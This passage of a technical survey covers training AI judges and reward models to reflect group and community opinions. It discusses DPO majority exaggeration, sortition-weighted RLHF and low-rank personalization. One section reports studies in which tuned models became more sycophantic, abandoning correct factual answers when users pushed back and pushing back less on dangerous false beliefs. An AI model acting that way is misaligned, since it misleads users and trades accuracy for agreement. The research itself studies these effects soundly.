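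A community that trains a judge on its own ratings may have data more like that in *Beyond Demographics* than like a national poll. The intimacy data have about six ratings per text, so one group's "average" may be the opinion of one or two people. Testing the judge on raters and texts left out of training would show whether it has learned anything that applies to other members.

Annotators' demographic traits may also matter more for some texts than for others. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) reports that including these traits improves hate speech detection when there is enough training data and the annotators in training and testing have similar backgrounds. Its method relies mainly on the text and uses traits to adjust the verdict when the prediction from the text is uncertain. The gains were mostly on those uncertain cases and on texts people disagreed about.

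### How a 55% majority becomes the whole group

A tuned model can also lose the minority's view, depending on what it is trained to reproduce. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 55% of a forum's members say a comment breaks the rules and 45% say it doesn't. If the training target is only the most common answer, training keeps raising the model's probability of "yes" even after it reaches 55%, until "no" has almost disappeared. On 100 such comments, the trained model would give the majority's verdict every time, even though 45% of members disagree with it.

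Direct preference optimization (DPO) can have a similar effect even when the data include every vote. DPO multiplies the margin described earlier by a constant, β, and converts the result into a probability with the function σ. If 55 people prefer reply A to reply B and 45 prefer B, the loss is lowest when

σ( β × margin ) = 0.55,

which means that β × margin is 0.20. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 2.0. Since the margin is a logarithm, A has become e² = 7.4 times as likely, relative to B, as it was in the frozen copy. If the frozen copy wrote the two replies equally often, the trained model would write A 88% of the time and B 12%.

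A reward model trained on the same votes would learn a score gap of 0.20 and correctly predict a 55% majority. The exaggeration affects models that generate text, including judges trained with DPO to write their verdicts as text.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed the problem during training. As DPO continued, the margins grew for replies that expressed the most common opinion. For replies that expressed the least common one, they were negative and kept falling. Their remedy is Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which separates the opinion from the reply. The model first produces a belief, b, and then a reply, y, that expresses it. For a question x, the probability of a reply is

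p(y | x) = Σ p(b | x) × p(y | b, x),

summed over the possible beliefs. Training has a separate goal for each factor.

1. The model learns to produce each belief as often as the group holds it. This part of the loss measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's belief probabilities and the group's shares, and adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the belief.
2. The model learns with DPO to prefer a reply that fits the stated belief over one that expresses a different belief.

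In the forum example, the model would start with "breaks the rules" 55% of the time and "doesn't break the rules" 45% of the time. Replies that defend the comment would no longer compete with replies that criticize it, because a defense would be correct only after "doesn't break the rules" and a criticism only after "breaks the rules".

Yao and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA questions, using answers from people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased each question as casual conversation and wrote a reply for every answer. The researchers then built preference pairs in which the chosen replies followed the country's opinion distribution and the rejected ones were random. They trained a separate model for each country. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's opinion distribution and its country's.

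| Model and country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO reduced the distance by 28% to 44% compared with SFT, while DPO increased it in every case. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of the loss separately, the belief part greatly reduced the distance and the DPO part did not. The improvement therefore comes from training on the group's full distribution, as in SubPOP. With GDPO, the model can also write replies.

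Those replies often failed to express the belief stated before them. GPT-4o rated only 47% to 63% of replies as expressing it with GDPO, compared with 35% to 47% with SFT. The opinions in the text a user reads could therefore be distributed quite differently from the model's stated beliefs. Yao and colleagues also don't describe keeping the test questions out of training, so the models may have been trained on reworded versions of them.

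In one published example, the question is how well the European Union has responded to climate change. SFT produced "somewhat good job", which 56% of people had chosen, and GDPO produced "very bad job", which 8% had chosen. GDPO can therefore return a minority view, but a single reply can't show whether it does so 8% of the time.

A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films, with the star rating as the belief. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution. However, that distribution includes a one-star rating from a librarian who complained that the disc skipped, which doesn't show what the librarian thought of the film.

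GDPO needs data with explicit beliefs, such as survey answers or star ratings. For other data, Yao and colleagues suggest having a language model infer the beliefs. They did not train a judge, but their method could be adapted to train one that states a verdict and then explains it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, preserve disagreement among annotators by learning a set of reward models instead of one. They aim to match the share of reward models that prefer a response to the share of annotators who prefer it. In the forum example, 55% of the reward models would side with the majority. The method needs neither the annotators' identities nor predefined groups. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also argue that standard preference learning favors widely held opinions, and propose a way to give each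 opinion influence in proportion to its share of the population.

### Whose answers are in the data

A judge that reproduces the whole spread of opinion in its training data is only as representative as the people who supplied the data. Large opinion polls correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting the answers. Suppose half of a community are graduates, but 80 of the 100 people who answer a survey are. Each graduate then gets a weight of 0.625 and each non-graduate a weight of 2.5. If 70% of the graduates and 30% of the others support a rule, the raw result is 62% and the weighted result is 50%. Because the 20 non-graduates now carry half the total weight, the weighted sample is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 64. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as a tendency for annoyed members to answer more often.

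Pew publishes weights with its surveys, but most other data on group preferences can't be corrected this way. Collections of posts overrepresent the most active members and leave out people who only read, which is one reason Suh and colleagues prefer surveys to online text. In forum votes, a quiet member counts as much as a talkative one on any one comment, but only members who saw the comment could vote, and the published totals don't show who voted. Paid raters can report their age or religion, which makes weighting possible, but they chose to do this kind of work.

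Swapping the group's name, as COMPO does in its wrong-subreddit control, can't reveal a skewed sample, because a model trained only on a forum's most active voters would still respond correctly to the forum's name.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM participants who had rated chatbot replies. Organizers of citizens' assemblies use sortition to choose members by lottery from volunteers, with quotas that make the result resemble the population. The paper set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each share to differ from the US figure by up to a tenth of that figure. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members.

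Many panels can meet the quotas. The lottery gives each one a probability, chosen to maximize the lowest individual chance of selection, then the second lowest, and so on. Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways.

- The hard panel is a single panel drawn from the lottery. Only its members' preferences enter training, and each member counts equally.
- The soft panel keeps everyone, but weights each person by their chance of being selected.

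Suppose a pool has three men and one woman, and a panel of two must have one of each. The woman is always selected, and each man has a one-in-three chance. The soft panel therefore gives the woman half of the total weight and each man a sixth. In general, if πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, Lᵢ the average loss on that person's preferences and k the size of the panel, the soft panel's loss is

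(1/k) Σ πᵢ × Lᵢ.

This is exactly the hard panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

The researchers trained Llama models with DPO and compared them on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, turned each principle into 40 questions and ranked the models' answers. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All the trained models received the same number of updates, so those with smaller datasets made more passes through their data.

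| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Passes through the data | Average number of rivals beaten (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | | | | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model beat the one trained on all raters in 61.8% of direct comparisons, and the soft panel's model beat it in 52.0%. The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

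Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, but this doesn't easily explain the gap between the two panels. Both give the same groups the same influence on average, so if representation were responsible for the improvement, the soft panel should have done nearly as well as the hard one. The hard panel may have done better because of which raters happened to be drawn. The ranking also follows the number of passes through the data. The researchers retrained the models for the two smaller datasets with fewer updates, so that their weights changed about as much as the others' had, and the order stayed the same. But the retrained models still made about 12 passes for the hard panel and 7 for the US sample. None of the five models was trained for equally long on a random panel of 145 raters, which would have separated the effect of the quotas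 from that of a small dataset.

The soft panel's small advantage also has two possible causes, the demographic weighting and a change in how much each rater counts. Before applying the weights, its loss gives every rater's preferences the same total influence, whereas in the unweighted version people who supplied more pairs count for more. That change alone could have produced the gain.

The panel matched US figures for traits such as age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the correction as useful but dependent on the data. The soft panel compared better with the hard panel where selecting the hard panel meant discarding much of the better data.

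A panel that meets its quotas may still not represent the community. Sana and colleagues set quotas for one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims without including a Muslim woman. In a panel of 145, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has only 14 or 15 members, and in Ali and colleagues' ratings, members of the same group often disagreed. If a single trait explains only a few percent of the variation in verdicts, two panels with identical demographics can still hold quite different views.

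How a panel's preferences are combined also matters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which a jury votes on responses. In tests on PRISM with simulated annotators, both the jury's membership and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially, especially when jurors' preferences differed widely.

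## Does opinion training carry over to other judgments, and do all groups gain equally?

A judge evaluates particular texts, so training it on a community's survey answers about issues helps only if its verdicts change as the community would want. The training may also change behavior that nobody meant to alter. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind GPO) studied both effects. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups, then tested them on new survey topics, personal conflicts and factual questions. These tests cover opinion prediction and generated text, while two other studies in this section tested verdicts directly.

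### Turning survey answers into chat replies

The 13 groups are two parties, two genders, and three categories each of education, income and marital status. The training data are pairs of chosen and rejected chat replies based on OpinionQA questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the user messages, which raise a topic without giving an opinion, and the replies. A classifier removed replies that refused or hedged. Of the 1,330 questions left, Zhao and colleagues set aside 265 for testing.

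One survey question asks whether people have reduced their work hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans, so the preferred replies in their training sets are opposite. Some of the "opinions", like this one, are facts about respondents' lives. Each group supplied 30 pairs per question, and groups that were compared with each other trained on the same questions. The team left out questions on which those groups all had the same top answer, because they didn't help tell the groups apart.

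The persona prompt described the user in a single line, such as "Political leaning: Democrat". It didn't instruct the model to answer as a Democrat, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that do.

The models trained with SFT or DPO received no group label during testing. If a test message had revealed that the user was a Republican, a model might have adapted its reply to that user, and the researchers could not have distinguished this from a lasting change in its weights. The factual questions contain no demographic information. For the personal conflicts, a language model removed posts that revealed the writer's traits. Three people checked 120 of the remaining posts and could still infer the writer's gender in 22 and marital status in 22. They could infer politics in only one, so the political results are the least likely to be affected by such clues.

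### Matching the right group

For each test question, Zhao and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the replies for the different options, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. They then selected the questions on which two groups had different top answers. The table shows how often, in percent, a model picked its own group's top answer, the other group's, or neither.

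| Method | Own group's answer | Other group's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.1 | 29.1 | 41.8 |
| Persona prompt | 30.2 | 28.2 | 41.6 |
| SFT | 37.7 | 30.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 28.0 | 31.4 |

The untuned model's first two figures must be equal because the same answers are scored against one group and then the other. With DPO, the match with a model's own group rose by 11.5 points and the match with the other group fell by 1.1, so the models learned something specific to their groups. Both figures would have risen if training had only taught the models to pick generally popular answers. With SFT, the match with the other group rose slightly, which suggests that a small part of its improvement was general. DPO separated the parties best, with a difference of 26.8 points between the own-group and other-group matches. The difference for marital status was 7.2 points.

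Comparing groups matters because fine-tuning can change a model's politics without teaching it any group's views. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, one to name sports teams from coastal states as its favorites and the other to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model on several of nine political questions, but usually in the same way. If only the Southern copy had been compared with the original, the change could have been mistaken for Southern opinion. The content of the training data can still matter. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training Gemma to classify neutral text barely changed its social score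 on the test, while training it on politically charged text clearly changed the score.

Even with DPO, the models picked their own group's answer only two times in five on new questions chosen because groups disagree on them. They picked neither group's answer on nearly a third of these questions, and when they picked one of the two, it was their own group's 59% of the time. Across all test questions, the average match rose from 40% before training to 47% after DPO. A top answer that leads by only a few points is hard to learn and to predict, because it may depend on who happened to respond.

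The results don't show that a tuned model is more accurate than national figures would be, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a rule that always gives the country's most common answer. Such a rule ignores the group, so it would match both groups equally often. If that answer were always the top answer of one of the two groups, the rule would score 50% in both columns, well above DPO's 40.6%.

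### Unequal gains

All 13 groups gained from DPO, but by different amounts. The next table gives the percentage of all test questions on which the model picked the group's top answer, averaged over the four models. It covers the three traits where at least one difference between groups was larger than chance would explain.

| Group | Untuned | SFT | DPO | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5 | 46.0 | 53.4 | 12.9 |
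| Republicans | 34.9 | 39.1 | 41.7 | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0 | 47.7 | 48.2 | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 8.8 |
| Previously married | 40.0 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
| Married or with a partner | 40.0 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 4.9 |

The gap between how well the models matched Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled with training, from 5.6 to 11.7 points. The models matched men slightly better than women before training, but women gained three times as much and ended 4.6 points ahead. Both patterns appeared in all four models. Never-married people gained more than married people in three of the four, though the margin of error for that difference only just excludes zero. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

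The amount of data can't explain these differences, because the groups in each comparison had the same number of pairs on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained less because instruction-tuned models already lean toward liberal opinions, which training had to work against. A model's initial lean can't explain all the differences, though, because the models started out closer to men and still moved further toward women. A group whose members agree with one another may also be easier to learn than a divided one. Zhao and colleagues propose training on random groups of respondents, which would show how large the differences can get between groups that differ only by chance.

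A developer who trains one judge per community in the same way could therefore get some judges that represent their communities much better than others. Averaging the results across communities would hide this difference. Zhao and colleagues don't call the difference unfair, because some groups' answers may be harder to predict.

### Personal conflicts and challenged answers

To look for changes outside the training task, Zhao and colleagues used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster. Each tuned model replied to 200 posts, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how warmly they affirmed the poster (validation), how much they hedged, and how far they accepted the poster's account.

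With DPO, validation rose in three of the four models tuned toward Democrats and fell in all four tuned toward Republicans. The average scores were 2.93 for the Democratic models and 2.66 for the Republican ones. Hedging and acceptance of the author's account depended mainly on the starting model, not on the group.

A model can reply more warmly to an author and still judge them less favorably. In one case, the author had refused to let their 14-year-old daughter join the school's astronomy club. The model tuned toward Democrats called the author a concerned parent but questioned the decision, while the model tuned toward Republicans said in cooler terms that the author was not at fault. In another case, a supervisor had accused the author of taking advantage after a long absence to be with their grandmother in the hospital. This time the model tuned toward Democrats excused the author and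 faulted the employer, while the one tuned toward Republicans defended workplace rules.

The factual test used 1,000 questions. After each answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Models tuned toward Democrats with DPO changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of the questions, and those tuned toward Republicans did so on about 13%. More than half of this difference came from Llama-3.1-8B, where the figures were 18.5% and 25.3%. In every case, the models tuned toward Democrats gave up fewer correct answers than the untuned model did. For three of the four base models, the challenge raised overall accuracy because the models changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

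As a side effect, SFT reduced hedging in all 52 models (13 groups times four base models), by more than a point on the five-point scale, while DPO barely changed it. This is probably because GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training replies to argue for one view without hedging. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, including their bluntness. DPO trains it to prefer the chosen replies to the rejected ones, which are just as blunt, so bluntness barely distinguishes them. Zhao and colleagues also point to DPO's frozen copy of the model, which discourages large changes.

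When a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points with SFT and 5.1 with DPO. Most of the difference comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with SFT. DPO also matched the group's opinions more closely than SFT in 83% of the study's 52 comparisons.

A single sycophancy score would have hidden much of this. For 9 of the 52 models trained with DPO, the shifts in the seven measures averaged close to zero, even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

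### Deference or a moral stance?

Validation may have changed because training made some models more sycophantic toward whoever is writing, or because it taught them a group's views on work and family, which they then applied to the people in the posts.

Preference training can teach a model to please. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if annotators tend to favor replies that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, even from data covering both sides of an issue. This is an unlikely explanation here, because the users in Zhao and colleagues' training messages don't express an opinion that a reply could agree with. More sycophancy should also have raised validation for both parties, but validation fell for Republicans.

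The two posts fit the second explanation better. For the hospital post, the most similar item in the training data was the question about reducing work hours, on which the two models had learned opposite answers. The similarity was only about 0.4, where 1 means identical, and it doesn't prove that this question caused the replies. A moral stance on family and work also doesn't explain why one group's models would retain more correct answers to factual questions.

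Zhao and colleagues only collected replies to the post's author. A better test would ask the tuned models about each post twice, once in a reply to the author and once as an outside evaluator. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did this with seven untuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven judged the same conflicts differently in the two settings, and their replies to users were more agreeable or noncommittal. If the difference between parties disappeared when the tuned models judged as outsiders, it would have come from how they treat users. If it remained, the models would have learned a moral stance that they would carry into their verdicts as judges.

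They also trained each model only once, with a single random seed, so a second run could give different results for individual groups. Agreement among four separately developed base models makes the main patterns more credible, but all four have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the survey data and groups are from the United States.

### From survey answers to verdicts

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested verdicts on conflicts from the same forum. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity, and had three models rate how much each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a LoRA adapter on the model's own ratings, with the ratings for that value replaced by 1. They trained another adapter on the unchanged ratings, so that only the altered ratings could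 explain a difference between the two.

In one example, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge the person who refused "in the wrong". Nie and colleagues took the change in the probability of the expected verdict, subtracted the change for the opposite verdict, and gave half credit for movement to "neutral". If the probability of "in the wrong" rises from 30% to 40% and that of "not in the wrong" falls from 60% to 50%, the gain is 20 points. The table gives the average gains in points, with conformity shown separately.

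| Model | SFT, average | DPO, average | Conformity, original wording (SFT) | Conformity, reworded (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | −2.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | −3.0 | 2.0 |

With SFT, training on ratings carried over to verdicts. Llama's average gain was equivalent to moving about 5% of the probability from one verdict to its opposite. The effect depended heavily on the value and the wording, so two questionnaires about the same value could affect a judge quite differently. Lowering the ratings for conformity moved verdicts slightly the wrong way until Nie and colleagues rewrote the statements to describe actions instead of rules and restraint. For the three other values they tried, rewriting the statements to describe rules and restraint instead of actions weakened the effect.

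DPO's failure doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, because Nie and colleagues trained their SFT and DPO models on different tasks. The SFT models learned to rate statements, which is already a form of judging, while the DPO models learned to prefer a statement to its opposite. Training on a task that resembles judging may carry over to verdicts more easily.

The ratings didn't come from a real community, and a rating of 1 is more extreme than most groups' averages would be. Raising a value's ratings to 6 had a much weaker effect than setting them to 1, partly because most ratings were already high. GPT-4o decided which verdict each value should favor, and two people found its choices generally reasonable.

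Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on real answers to the World Values Survey, then had the models decide whether 68,607 texts from those cultures were offensive. Training raised the average F1 score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 23.8% to 27.2%, but lowered that of the instruction-tuned version from 30.0% to 28.0%. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers after training, so part of the base model's improvement may come from following instructions better rather than from knowing what each culture finds offensive.

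If the adapters had learned their own cultures' standards, each should have done best on texts from its own culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results. An average of 1 would mean that every culture's own adapter was the best. The instruction-tuned Llama reached only 0.76, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.92. The survey data was then supplemented with short stories about everyday norms. A description of how people are expected to behave at dinner is closer to a verdict than a rating of how important family is. Adding the stories raised Llama's average to 0.89 and its F1 score by 11 points, but made little difference for Gemma and Qwen.

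Training also changed scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The base Llama scored 35.1%, and the adapters averaged slightly less, at 33.6%. Individual adapters differed much more, with the Bengali one scoring 48.7% and the Turkish one 19.7%. The adapters are unlikely to have learned or forgotten that much about academic subjects from a survey about values, and some of the variation probably comes from the form of the answers. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Gemma on stories alone, its score dropped to 8%, far below chance, and they suggest that it had become worse at following instructions.

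### Other topics and harmful content

Feng and colleagues had already shown that training classifiers on partisan text can change their verdicts on hate speech. More recent studies of generated text show that training on one topic can change what a model writes about many others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, factually defensible answers that leaned either left or right. Each copy also shifted in the political direction of its training data on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt produced most of the change on economics but much less of it on other topics.

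This kind of spread is a problem for a community whose views don't follow party lines. If its members are conservative on taxes and liberal on policing, a judge trained only on their answers about taxes could become too conservative on policing.

The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time when asked open questions, such as what it thought about a particular group of people, while the original model never did. A GPT-4.1 judge also scored replies to prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (the maximum). The copy trained on left-leaning answers scored 0.37 and the right-leaning copy scored 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the original. Part of the change was therefore a greater tendency to say extreme things of any kind.

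The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, and answers in the tone of an ordinary chatbot weakened it in GPT-4.1. On OpinionQA, a partisan score that started at 0.05 moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of general chatbot data removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that some units inside a model influence its stance on many political topics, while others influence it on only one. By inhibiting the general units during training, they reduced the spread to unrelated topics by 20% on average without losing the intended change.

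Training on values can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models toward one of 15 values at a time and named the value in the prompt. Models trained toward empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests. Those trained toward creativity refused fewer, with a larger drop than models trained toward violence or deception. Training toward any of the 15 values made models more validating. In Zhao and colleagues' study, by contrast, validation rose for some groups and fell for others, perhaps because its chosen and rejected replies came from the same model and differed mainly in the opinion they defended.

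General ability tests would have missed most of these changes. In Arora and colleagues' study, scores hardly changed on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GSM8K scores also stayed within one point of the original in all of Graham and colleagues' models except one trained on false claims about food safety. Another model, trained on accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, did as well at math as before, but its score for pushing back when users described dangerous false beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

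## How little data is enough?

"Little data" can mean few people asked, few questions or texts answered, few training examples made from the answers, or little data borrowed from other groups. Suppose a residents' association polls 200 members on 20 questions with four options each. It collects 4,000 answers, but a method that learns from group shares receives only 20 opinion distributions. GPO treats each option as a separate point, so it gets 80 points. A developer who rewords every question ten ways gets 200 training examples but no new opinions. The model may also have trained on thousands of answers from other groups before it receives the association's.

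The survey studies in this section tested opinion prediction. The studies of choices between responses and of offensive texts tested judging.

### How many people to ask

A small sample can show the wrong majority, however good the training method is. In the earlier example, 55% of a forum's members say a comment breaks the rules and 45% say it doesn't. If n members chosen at random answer, the probability that exactly k of them say it breaks the rules is

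C(n, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 30 people, the terms from k = 0 to k = 14 add up to 23.1%, which is the chance that the sample shows a majority for the wrong side. The term for k = 15, a tie, is 12.4%.

| People asked | Right majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.5% | 12.4% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
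| 400 | 97.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

If every question in a dataset split this way, 30 people answered each one, and a coin toss settled ties, 29% of the majority labels would be wrong. A judge that always picked the true majority's answer would match 71% of these labels. Training on many questions can average out some of the errors, because a pattern that runs through hundreds of questions doesn't depend on any single label. But no method can tell from 30 answers alone which answer has the true majority on a single question.

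Training on the full shares does less damage than training on the majority answer. If 14 of the 30 people say the comment breaks the rules, the sample share is 47%, which is 8 points below the true share of 55%, but the majority label is wrong. Asking the same 30 people more questions doesn't solve the problem, since a sample with too many strict members will probably lean the same way on other comments.

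### How many questions to ask

Suh and colleagues trained three models on random subsets of SubPOP containing between 25% and 87.5% of its training data. Training on a quarter of the data, equivalent to about 800 questions answered by all 22 groups, gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on the full set.

They then plotted distance against the amount of data on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line for each model. The lines had similar slopes, which suggests that the rate of improvement depends more on the data and the task than on the model. They extended the line for Mistral-7B and estimated that 25 times as much data would lower its Wasserstein distance from 0.096 to 0.07. For comparison, two samples of the same people differ by 0.031.

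A straight line on such a chart means that each doubling of the data cuts the distance by the same percentage. The estimate for Mistral-7B implies that

distance = 0.096 × k^(−0.098),

where k is the amount of data as a multiple of the full training set. Each doubling would cut the distance by about 6.6%, so halving it would take nearly 1,200 times as much data.

The line is a reasonable guide to what doubling SubPOP would achieve, but a weak one for 25 times the data, because the subsets cover only a fourfold range. A curve that levels off at a distance of 0.08 could stay within 0.001 of the straight line over that range, yet give about 0.084 instead of 0.07 at 25 times the data. A dataset that large would have about 80,000 questions, and the new ones would also have to be as varied as the existing ones. Larger collections exist, such as Imam's 12 million answer distributions, but adding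 data from other surveys would change the mix of questions as well as the number.

### Data borrowed from other groups

GPO needs far fewer answers from a new group because it has already learned from other groups which answers tend to go together. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Nigeria by varying the number of context samples. GPO's alignment score improved with fewer than 10 samples. Listing the samples in a prompt also helped, but the gains leveled off and the results varied more between runs. SFT and a reward model, both trained only on the Nigerian samples, improved slowly as samples were added. The test covered only one country, with three runs per method.

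In the main tests, 15 to 20 samples from a new group were too few on their own to train a reward model. Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model fitted the details of its few examples instead of learning something that applied to new questions.

GPO had the same samples but could also draw on the answers of 9 to 18 other US groups. With Alpaca's embeddings, its average score on new groups was 0.920 when 40% of the 22 groups were in training, 0.926 with 60% and 0.946 with 80%. The distance from the new groups' answers thus fell by about a third, from 0.080 to 0.054, when the number of training groups doubled, without any more answers from the new groups. Part of the change may come from differences in the test groups, which varied between the three splits. Still, a community can't expect the same results from 15 questions if nobody has collected comparable answers from other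 groups.

### A few weights for each person

Borrowing also works for choices between texts. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use many people's choices to train a small set of shared scoring functions. (The name is short for "low-rank reward modeling".) For each person, the method learns only how much weight to give each function. If R₁ to R_B are the scores that B shared functions give a reply, the person's own score for it is

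w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B,

where the weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Training first fits the functions and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new person, the functions stay fixed and only the weights change.

Suppose three functions give reply A scores of 2, 0 and 1, and give reply B scores of 0, 1 and 1. A person with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would score A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, which means a 77% chance of preferring A. A person with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would score A at 0.5 and B at 0.8, which means a 43% chance of preferring A. A few choices can be enough to tell these two people apart, because the method fits only a few weights for each person.

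The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for new people.

| Data | Choices per new person | Choices used to train the shared functions | Ordinary reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 45,000 from 1,000 users | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 2,000 from 20 people | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 3,000 from 20 people | 64.3 | 66.7 |
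| PRISM | about 4 | about 2,500 from 643 people | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The simulated data suit LoRe unusually well, because each simulated user's preferences are a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the ordinary reward model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the shared data grew by half, mostly because the ordinary model improved.

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four choices per person. *One Adapts to Any*, which also weights shared scoring functions, beat an ordinary reward model on PRISM by only 0.9 points. In Bose and colleagues' own test, two other personalization methods did worse than the ordinary reward model on new users. LoRe's accuracy did rise steadily with more choices per person on all three datasets, which suggests the individual weights matter. But another team would need to repeat the PRISM test before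 anyone relies on only four choices per person.

LoRe represents individuals, but a community could fit one set of weights to its pooled votes or a separate set for each member. Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* gives each member of a jury a separate set, so developers can add jurors later without retraining the shared functions. The test used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each juror had one weight for each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. After 20 comparisons per juror, the fitted weights ranked 86% to 91% of new response pairs in the same order as the true weights.

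This is a best case, because the jurors' true preferences depended only on the six concerns that the method measured. Real people may care about something that the shared functions don't measure, such as humor, and no choice of weights can account for it.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can be from the population's current values. The limit is the sum of three errors, which come from having too few comparisons per juror, too few jurors, and jurors whose data have become outdated. If the population's values shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury keeps the last ω rounds, the error from outdated jurors is at most

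(ω − 1) × δ / 2.

With five rounds and a shift of 0.02 per round, that is 0.04. The error from having too few jurors is harder to reduce. Halving the bound on that error would take more than 32 times as many jurors, at the rate Freedman expects with six weights. Twenty comparisons may therefore be enough to learn one juror's preferences, but they don't make a small jury representative.

### Changing how much each quality counts

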